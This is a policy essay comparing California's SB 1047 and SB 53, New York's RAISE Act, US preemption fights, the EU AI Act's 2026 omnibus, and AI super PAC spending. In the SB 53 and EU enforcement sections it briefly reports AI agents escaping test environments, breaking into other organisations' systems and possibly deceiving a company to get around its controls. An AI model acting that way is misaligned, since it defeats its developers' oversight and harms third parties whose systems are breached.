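Two objections to SB 1047 deserve more weight than the talk of jail. One concerns open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and change. The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. But its safety tests had to account for modifications by others, including the removal of safeguards, and the release ban also covered modified copies. A company that had published a model's weights would have had to predict what strangers might do with them, because it could not cut off a dangerous user as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

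An honest developer might have concluded that no safeguard would survive publication, and stopped publishing. Universities and start-ups that build on free models would have lost the most. The drafting was also muddled. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned models covered copies whose fine-tuning stayed under a computing limit but cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap modifications that people worried about. Still, few open models cost more than $100 million to train in 2024. And if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, there is more reason for caution because nobody can recall it once it is published.

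The broader objection, like Dickinson's, was that lawmakers were writing rules before anyone understood the risk. In 2024 nobody had good evidence about which tests predict a catastrophe. But an analysis from the California State Assembly quotes a warning that while early measures may turn out to be useless, waiting for stronger evidence could make mitigation impossible if AI abilities suddenly leap ahead.

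### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener drew on that report for SB 53, according to a California Senate Rules Committee analysis (2025). Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto. The table compares SB 1047 as passed with the law now in force, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

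| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Must satisfy a duty of reasonable care | The company sets its own terms, publishes them and must follow them |
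| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Permitted once the company publishes a transparency report |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, where there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
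| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

SB 53 contains nothing that could stop a release. It provides only for penalties, whereas SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general ask a court for an order against a developer. For a company that barely meets SB 53's revenue test, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 53 also dropped a rule that would have made owners of large computing clusters check who was renting enough capacity to train a frontier model. Its special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious incidents, while SB 1047 would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

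The duties that survived in SB 53 mostly require developers to disclose information. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan, so a promise that was voluntary is now legally binding. But the company still decides what to promise, and it can change the plan if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

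The narrowest part of SB 53 is its definition of an incident. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is hurt, whereas SB 1047 would have counted a theft that clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face hack killed and injured no one, so it would probably fall under SB 53 only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

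The narrower bill still had opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Business Software Alliance, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet. The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, argued that the law would burden start-ups, expose trade secrets and rely on an arbitrary cost threshold of $100 million. The final text contains no such threshold, lets companies redact trade secrets and exempts smaller developers from nearly all the duties. The Senate passed an early version 37–0 in May 2025, before the Assembly added the safety rules. The final votes were 45–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

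SB 53 meets most of the earlier objections. It creates no new agency, prescribes no technical standard and does not penalise developers for releasing a risky model, so open-weight developers remain free to publish. The law also provides for collecting evidence, which addresses the complaint that nobody understood the risk. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year. This seems a good approach, though the narrow definition of an incident will limit how much evidence the state receives.

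SB 53 does not meet Newsom's own objection to SB 1047. It keeps the computing threshold he criticised and adds a revenue test, so it covers fewer companies than the computing threshold alone would. The legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Newsom could fairly reply that a size threshold does less harm in a disclosure law than in one that bans releases. But he signed a bill with the flaw he had cited in his veto, which suggests that SB 1047's severity bothered him more than its narrowness.

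### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending from the AI industry. The version the legislature passed was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

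In December 2025, New York governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the state's AI bill on the condition that the legislature amend it afterwards. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and California's SB 53 gave her a ready-made alternative. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom had offered his law as a blueprint for other states. The amendments removed the bill's release ban, adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

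New York kept some duties stricter than California's. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, the legislature voted to ban releases that posed an unreasonable risk, and the governor insisted on a law without the ban.

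### How a preemption clause works

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two directly conflict, even if Congress has not mentioned the states. Congress can also write a preemption clause that specifies which state laws it overrides. California's SB 53 has a similar clause for local rules. It overrides those that the state's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

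Suppose a federal law gave companies seven days to report an incident. If that deadline were a floor, New York's stricter 72-hour rule would stand, while companies in California would have to meet the seven-day limit. If it were a ceiling, seven days would be the limit everywhere, and New York could not require faster reporting. A moratorium would set no federal deadline and would stop both states from enforcing their own rules.

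The first federal attempt was a ten-year moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican budget bill of 2025. Section 43201(c) would have stopped states and localities from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems." Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that it would have barred even state laws that didn't conflict with federal law, and thinks this may have strained constitutional limits. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate but must stick to budget matters, so the Senate version, from Republican Ted Cruz, would have cut federal funding to states that enforced AI laws, as Butler explains in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025).

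On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove the provision. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear he would lose.

Supporters of blocking state AI laws tried again that autumn by seeking to add the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump endorsed the idea, but on 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, admitted that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

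### Why the coalition held

The opponents had little in common. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* lists child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. They united because the proposal was so broad. A ban on all state AI laws threatened protections for children, workers and consumers as well as rules on frontier models, which gave each of these scattered groups, in Olson's terms, a concentrated stake in defeating it.

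The moratorium also offered nothing to replace the laws it would preempt. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) that the main complaint about the moratorium was that "you can’t preempt something with nothing". Even a senator who was happy with light regulation could see that the moratorium left voters with no regulation at all.

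Procedure worked against the industry too. In Sacramento the industry needed only the governor's veto, but in Washington it needed Congress to pass something, and it faced the same veto points that make federal safety laws hard to pass. The defeats fit the finding of Baumgartner and his colleagues that money is better at protecting the status quo than at changing it. They don't show that the industry was weak in general.

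### Pressure without a statute

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order could not preempt state law itself, because only Congress can do that, but it called for a legislative proposal that would spare state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and government's own use of AI. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, still objected that "an executive order can’t block states", as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

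The order had some effect without a court ruling. Lawmakers in Virginia held back on AI legislation after the threat to broadband funds, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), even though the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming the offending laws. In Colorado, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a 2024 AI law. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with one based on giving people notice, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 despite CCIA's request for a veto. The threat of litigation seems to have weakened some state laws and deterred others, but it has not stopped states from regulating AI.

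On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework was four pages long and imposed no obligations on anyone, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Republican leaders considered attaching federal preemption of state AI laws to a package of children's online safety bills, which they hoped would attract Democrats (PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*).

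### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a more serious trade. Their draft would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but let them keep regulating how people use AI. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the auditing duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

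The draft was stricter than SB 53 on audits and penalties. But the Business Software Alliance, which had opposed SB 53, supported it, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to its preemption clause. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) also reports that the Democrats who chair their party's House commission on AI refused to treat the draft as a basis for talks. The software companies' support suggests that they preferred a strict federal rule to an open-ended series of state ones.

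When the draft was split up, its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. The act has a narrower preemption clause, which bars states from placing new obligations on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena reported that Trahan's office acknowledged the act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

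### Is there a patchwork?

The industry's main argument for preemption is that companies cannot comply with 50 sets of rules. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on CCIA's own guess about how much state laws slow adoption. The number of laws also overstates the burden on companies, since MultiState finds that most of them set up study committees, offer guidance to schools or otherwise place no duties on companies that build or use AI.

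State laws do sometimes impose conflicting requirements. Matthew Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. But that example concerns children's online safety, which the executive order, the White House's legislative proposals and the FRONTIER Act all commit to leaving largely to the states.

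The argument is weakest for frontier safety, where state laws have converged. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, and life-threatening ones within 24, would meet the deadlines of both California and New York. California's SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict. The frontier laws could still diverge. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the state laws differ (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)).

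A better argument for a federal rule is that nobody trains a separate model for each state. If California banned the release of a model, its maker would probably have to change the model for everyone, so California's legislators would be deciding for people who never elected them. Fiefia, who wants states to keep their power over deepfakes and fraud, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This argument supports a strong federal law, but not a ban on state laws while there is no federal one.

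### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause so that the federal rule sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. The preemption change would remove much of the bill's appeal to companies, since they would have to meet both the federal rule and any stricter state rule.

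Democrats still lack the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. In the House, they would be about 31 votes short of an override. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an opening for light-touch rules because a bill will need Trump's agreement. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts that state laws will remain the standard companies have to meet. The election also left the executive order and the Justice Department's task force in place, as Jones Walker notes in *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026).

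Schruers, Fiefia and Alan Butler disagreed at a panel on 1 December about how much power states should keep. Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center and opposes broad preemption. Keith reports that none of the three was confident that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

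## Why did the European Union reopen its AI law?

The European Union (EU) shows how much the US record on AI policy depends on American conditions. The EU has no super PACs, the US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and in 2024 it passed a comprehensive AI law, which Congress has not done. Yet in July 2026, days before much of that law was due to apply, the EU postponed a large part of it. Opponents had focused mainly on the law's details, such as the wording of a voluntary code and when its requirements would take effect.

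### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of practices and places its main duties on two groups.

Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Makers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties are the Act's main contribution to AI risk policy.

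The second group makes or uses "high-risk" systems. Some assist the police or help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place on a course. Others are safety components in products such as medical devices and toys. Makers of high-risk systems must control data quality, keep records and allow for human oversight. A company may decide that its system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow task, but it must then list the system in an EU database.

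The rules on general-purpose models nearly disappeared. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the Council, where national governments negotiate, proposed in late 2022 to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament wanted binding duties. In November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers instead follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lay in how people used AI rather than in the models.

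The French and German governments hoped that two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, would compete with American ones. Both companies lobbied, but a government that wants a national champion may protect it without much lobbying, so this is partly a case of structural power. American companies lobbied too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech’s last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* describes executives meeting EU commissioners and heads of state before the negotiations.

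Negotiators kept binding rules after 36 hours of talks in December 2023, but in a weaker form than Parliament wanted. They left much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice.

### How the Code of Practice changed

The Code sets out how a company can meet its duties under the Act. A company that signs gets a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One that refuses must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way.

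Independent experts chaired the drafting, and the Commission admitted nearly 400 organisations. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. But the developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and about half of the companies invited were American. Everyone else had to submit questions in advance and could respond during meetings only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when they learned that only minor changes were still possible.

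These details come from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so their descriptions of motive need some caution. But they obtained confidential lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. The papers show what the companies wanted before the drafters made their changes.

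| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | An optional risk, to consider if it is foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
| Training data from third parties | Copyright "due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
| Copyright-infringing uses of a model | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

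According to *From bad to worse*, a protest by the picture agency association CEPIC, the third draft also removed a general requirement that developers have lawful access to the works they train on.

Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for the change on discrimination. This is better evidence of influence than a spending total because it links a specific request to a specific amendment. But the drafters might have made the change anyway. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and small, old models can discriminate too, so the drafters had their own legal reason to treat discrimination differently. Birhane and colleagues cite an account of human rights protections becoming optional, and the Code's treatment of discrimination is the strongest support for it.

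The companies had leverage partly because the Code was voluntary. A code that no major developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission, and Meta and Google both cast doubt on signing while the drafters were still working. In February 2025 Meta's Joel Kaplan called the Code "unworkable and infeasible", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025). The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission against the Code, as Kroet reported that April in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025).

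The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The safety chapter, the most important part for people worried mainly about catastrophe, survived. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An employee of an AI governance group told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but far less than the copyright measures. Copyright rules threatened the supply of training data, whereas several developers already tested for dangerous abilities.

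OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's AI Code. Meta refused, and Kaplan argued that the Code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

### The competitiveness argument

By then the political mood had changed. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He traced much of the productivity gap with the United States to technology and argued that the EU's many overlapping rules made it hard for young companies to grow. EU leaders took up the report the next month and soon called for a "simplification revolution". From February 2025 the Commission proposed ten packages, or "omnibuses", to simplify laws on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence, according to the Council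 of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI Act was therefore one target of a much wider campaign, and AI companies were not solely responsible for its reopening.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause before the AI Act's key duties took effect. Mistral's signature was a little surprising. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued earlier that year that Europe's main problems were a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, rather than regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause at the time, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules.

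### What the companies asked for and what the Commission proposed

The Commission published its Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The proposal would have delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems until standards or other guidance were ready and a transition period had passed. It also set a final date by which the duties would apply regardless.

The proposal resembled what the industry had requested. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the two. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, had asked for a delay until at least 12 months after standards were published. The trade group CCIA wanted a similar delay for the whole Act, and Meta wanted the Act's implementation and enforcement paused. According to the report, the digital industry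 spends €151 million a year on EU lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. That money covers lobbying on all digital laws, including the EU's data protection rules, which were being revised in the same package.

The European Commission had a practical reason for delay, because the harmonised standards were late. A harmonised standard is a technical document that turns a legal duty, such as making a system "robust", into tests and procedures. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, every company has to guess what a regulator will accept, and small companies can least afford lawyers to advise them. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) cites the missing standards and member states' delays in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would check products. The full set of standards might not arrive before December 2026,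 four months after the original deadline, according to a law firm's note quoted by longform.social.

The lack of standards explains the delay well but some of the other changes poorly. The Commission also wanted to drop the duty to register systems that companies had judged not to be high-risk. DigitalEurope and another trade group had asked for this change, which was unrelated to the missing standards. Without the register, outsiders would have had little chance of spotting a company that had wrongly exempted itself.

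The Commission's supporting analysis was thin. It estimated that the changes would save €297 million to €433 million, a small sum for an economy the size of the EU's. It did no formal impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. But the amendments included a 16-month delay to rules on hiring and credit, which the Commission could have compared with keeping the original date. The Commission consulted widely, and most of those who replied wanted simpler rules.

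### What the EU adopted

Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Lawmakers replaced the Commission's floating date with fixed ones. The law firm Cooley explains the changes in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

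| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
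| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Lawmakers refused to abolish the register but simplified it. They also restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data to look for bias, a limit the Commission had wanted to loosen. The ban on sexual images was new and followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot.

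The hardest fight was over industrial products. Industry's most visible advocate was the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who told chief executives in April 2026 that he would try to free industrial AI from a regulatory "straightjacket". Siemens, a German engineering company, complained of double regulation because existing safety laws already covered its products. Parliament wanted to move whole categories of products out of the Act's direct reach. Most national governments resisted, and talks collapsed, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

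The deal a week later exempted only machinery, leaving medical devices and toys under the law. The Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so the exemption will be harmless if the Commission does this properly. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimated that the change would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. That may be a real saving, since a second safety check on the same machine may add little safety.

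Consumer and industry groups were both dissatisfied with the deal. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the European consumer organisation BEUC said it created "dangerous loopholes", while the technology industry association CCIA called the postponement the "bare minimum". Amnesty International and other rights groups had urged lawmakers to reject the deal in a joint statement, *EU*, arguing that it would encourage more lobbying to reopen laws.

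Companies failed to get preemption in Washington because they needed Congress to act. They also needed new legislation in Brussels, and they got some. Much of the difference came from the Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws and took up the cause. The deadline also helped. If lawmakers had done nothing, the high-risk rules would have applied on 2 August without the accompanying standards, so even supporters of the Act had a reason to vote for delay.

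### What resistance did not stop

The omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models, but it gave more powers to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises them. The office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission estimated that the office would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks. It could move 15 people from other work but needed new money for the other 38, and a company could easily outlast a regulator that had too few experts.

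Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a maker of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The first test came quickly, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information, with advice from a scientific panel that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal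 proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the replies.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face hack. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support, because it requires makers of the most capable models to reduce risks that arise from development as well as from sale.

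The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the drafters meant planned trials outside the laboratory, which does not seem to include an escape. The exemption would help a company much less if the escaped model was already on sale. The Commission had acknowledged in its omnibus proposal that companies needed guidance on the research exemptions, though its examples were medicines and medical devices.

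Both readings have drawbacks. On the official's reading, a company would learn that the law applied to a test only after the test had gone wrong. On the lawyers' reading, a developer could run a dangerous new, unreleased model in its own laboratory for months without the law requiring any precautions.

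## Can campaign money decide AI policy?

The United States, unlike the EU, has super PACs, so a few donors there can pay for as much election advertising as they like. In 2026, two networks of AI super PACs spent money on opposite sides of the debate over regulation. Their spending seems to have decided few seats, but election results are a poor guide to whether it made legislators more cautious.

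### The method and its logic

The AI networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections. As Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method, a group collects a very large fund, punishes a few candidates who want rules its donors dislike, and gives to allies or possible allies in both parties. Fairshake's most prominent target was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Crypto groups put $40 million behind his Republican opponent, and Brown lost. Several of the members Fairshake helped elect then joined the committees that drafted a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, according to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*

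Most of crypto's favoured candidates were likely to win without its help. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), an advocacy group linked to the crypto exchange Coinbase endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, of whom 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning. Giving small sums to near-certain winners rewards loyalty and gives the group an impressive win rate to show other politicians.

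The advertisements rarely mention the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, the larger of the two AI networks at its launch, planned to talk about the economy and immigration even if that meant leaving AI out. According to Americans for Financial Reform, a group critical of the industry, the network praised two Democrats in Illinois for voting years earlier for the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law. A voter can respond to such an advertisement without agreeing with its sponsor about AI, or even knowing who the sponsor is.

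Economists have a theory of why a group would give to safe candidates and keep most of its money in reserve. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, model a race in which candidate A wins if

b + ε + W(τ_A) − W(τ_B) + m_A − m_B > 0

Here b is the voters' average lean towards A and ε is luck. The term τ is how much of the industry's preferred policy a candidate supports, and W(τ) is the effect of that support on voters, which is negative because they dislike the policy. The last two terms are the money spent for each candidate, and a dollar has the same size of effect whichever candidate it is spent for.

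Suppose an industry offers candidate A $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent B $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would leave A $12,000 worse off relative to B, so she will support the industry unless doing so loses her enough votes to outweigh that difference. The industry spends only $2,000. Chamon and Kaplan use such unspent threats to explain why the sugar industry gave only $2.8 million over two years, while federal protection was worth more than $1 billion to it in 1998 alone. In data on House elections from 1984 to 1990, they found that interest groups without a party allegiance gave mainly to candidates who won easily and hardly ever to both sides of a race.

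In the model, a modest threat wins a lot of support when voters care little about a policy, because W(τ) is close to zero, but much less when they care a great deal. This suggests the method could fail on policies that matter to voters. The model also assumes that advertising works equally well whoever pays for it, but in 2026 some candidates campaigned on the AI industry's support for their opponents.

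### Who paid

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025. It reported raising $50.3 million by the end of that year, and $50 million of that came from four people who gave $12.5 million each: OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Brockman gave his own money, though headlines often call the group OpenAI's super PAC. The network has a Democratic arm called Think Big, a Republican arm called American Mission, and a nonprofit called Build American AI.

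The group had announced a much larger total of $125 million. NOTUS (2026) reported both figures, and the filings of the two smaller super PACs account for only $750,000 of the gap. The rest was probably pledges and money for the nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. A nonprofit can also run ads about a candidate's record on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to report its total income to the tax authorities once a year.

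Public First, the rival network, wants stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. It too has a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Anthropic chose to disclose its gifts, which had reached $40 million by August, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million, according to Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The condition may have little effect, because a gift that pays for the nonprofit's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

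There are also two smaller efforts. Meta prepared to spend $65 million on state races, where campaigns cost less and most AI laws originate. In June 2026, Democratic operatives formed the Guardrails Alliance to oppose Leading the Future. Its donors include current and former OpenAI employees.

### The New York primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first major target. He was running for a safely Democratic House seat in Manhattan, so the Democratic primary would in effect decide the winner.

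Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Published totals for spending in his favor differ because they count different groups: $13 million for one Public First super PAC, $15 million in later reports for the Public First network, and nearly $19 million for all the AI groups that supported him. The $27 million in the headline of Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, is the sum of the $19 million and the $8 million, although neither company paid for all the spending on its supposed side.

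On 23 June Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. So the larger AI spender lost, but Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg.

Leading the Future's campaign may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous. Calvin wanted Bores to win, so he had a reason to say the attacks backfired. Support for Bores could also have grown for other reasons, including $19 million of friendly advertising, and one race isn't enough to separate these effects.

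The money did little to change the district's vote on AI policy, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also promised to pursue regulation. The spending may have been aimed at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs partly aim at "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signaled that politicians who pushed AI rules without the industry would become targets, while Public First signaled that they would have help.

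Leading the Future also lost some support because of the race. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

### Counting the money in November

By November, news reports were citing several large totals for technology money in the elections. Most of these totals are consistent with each other if crypto and AI money are counted separately.

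| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $250 million | All crypto and AI groups, by White's count |
| $166 million | Fairshake, the main crypto network |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, on 68 House and Senate seats |
| More than $63 million | Public First, by its own count |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future |
| $50.7 million | Both AI networks' reported spending in the primaries alone |

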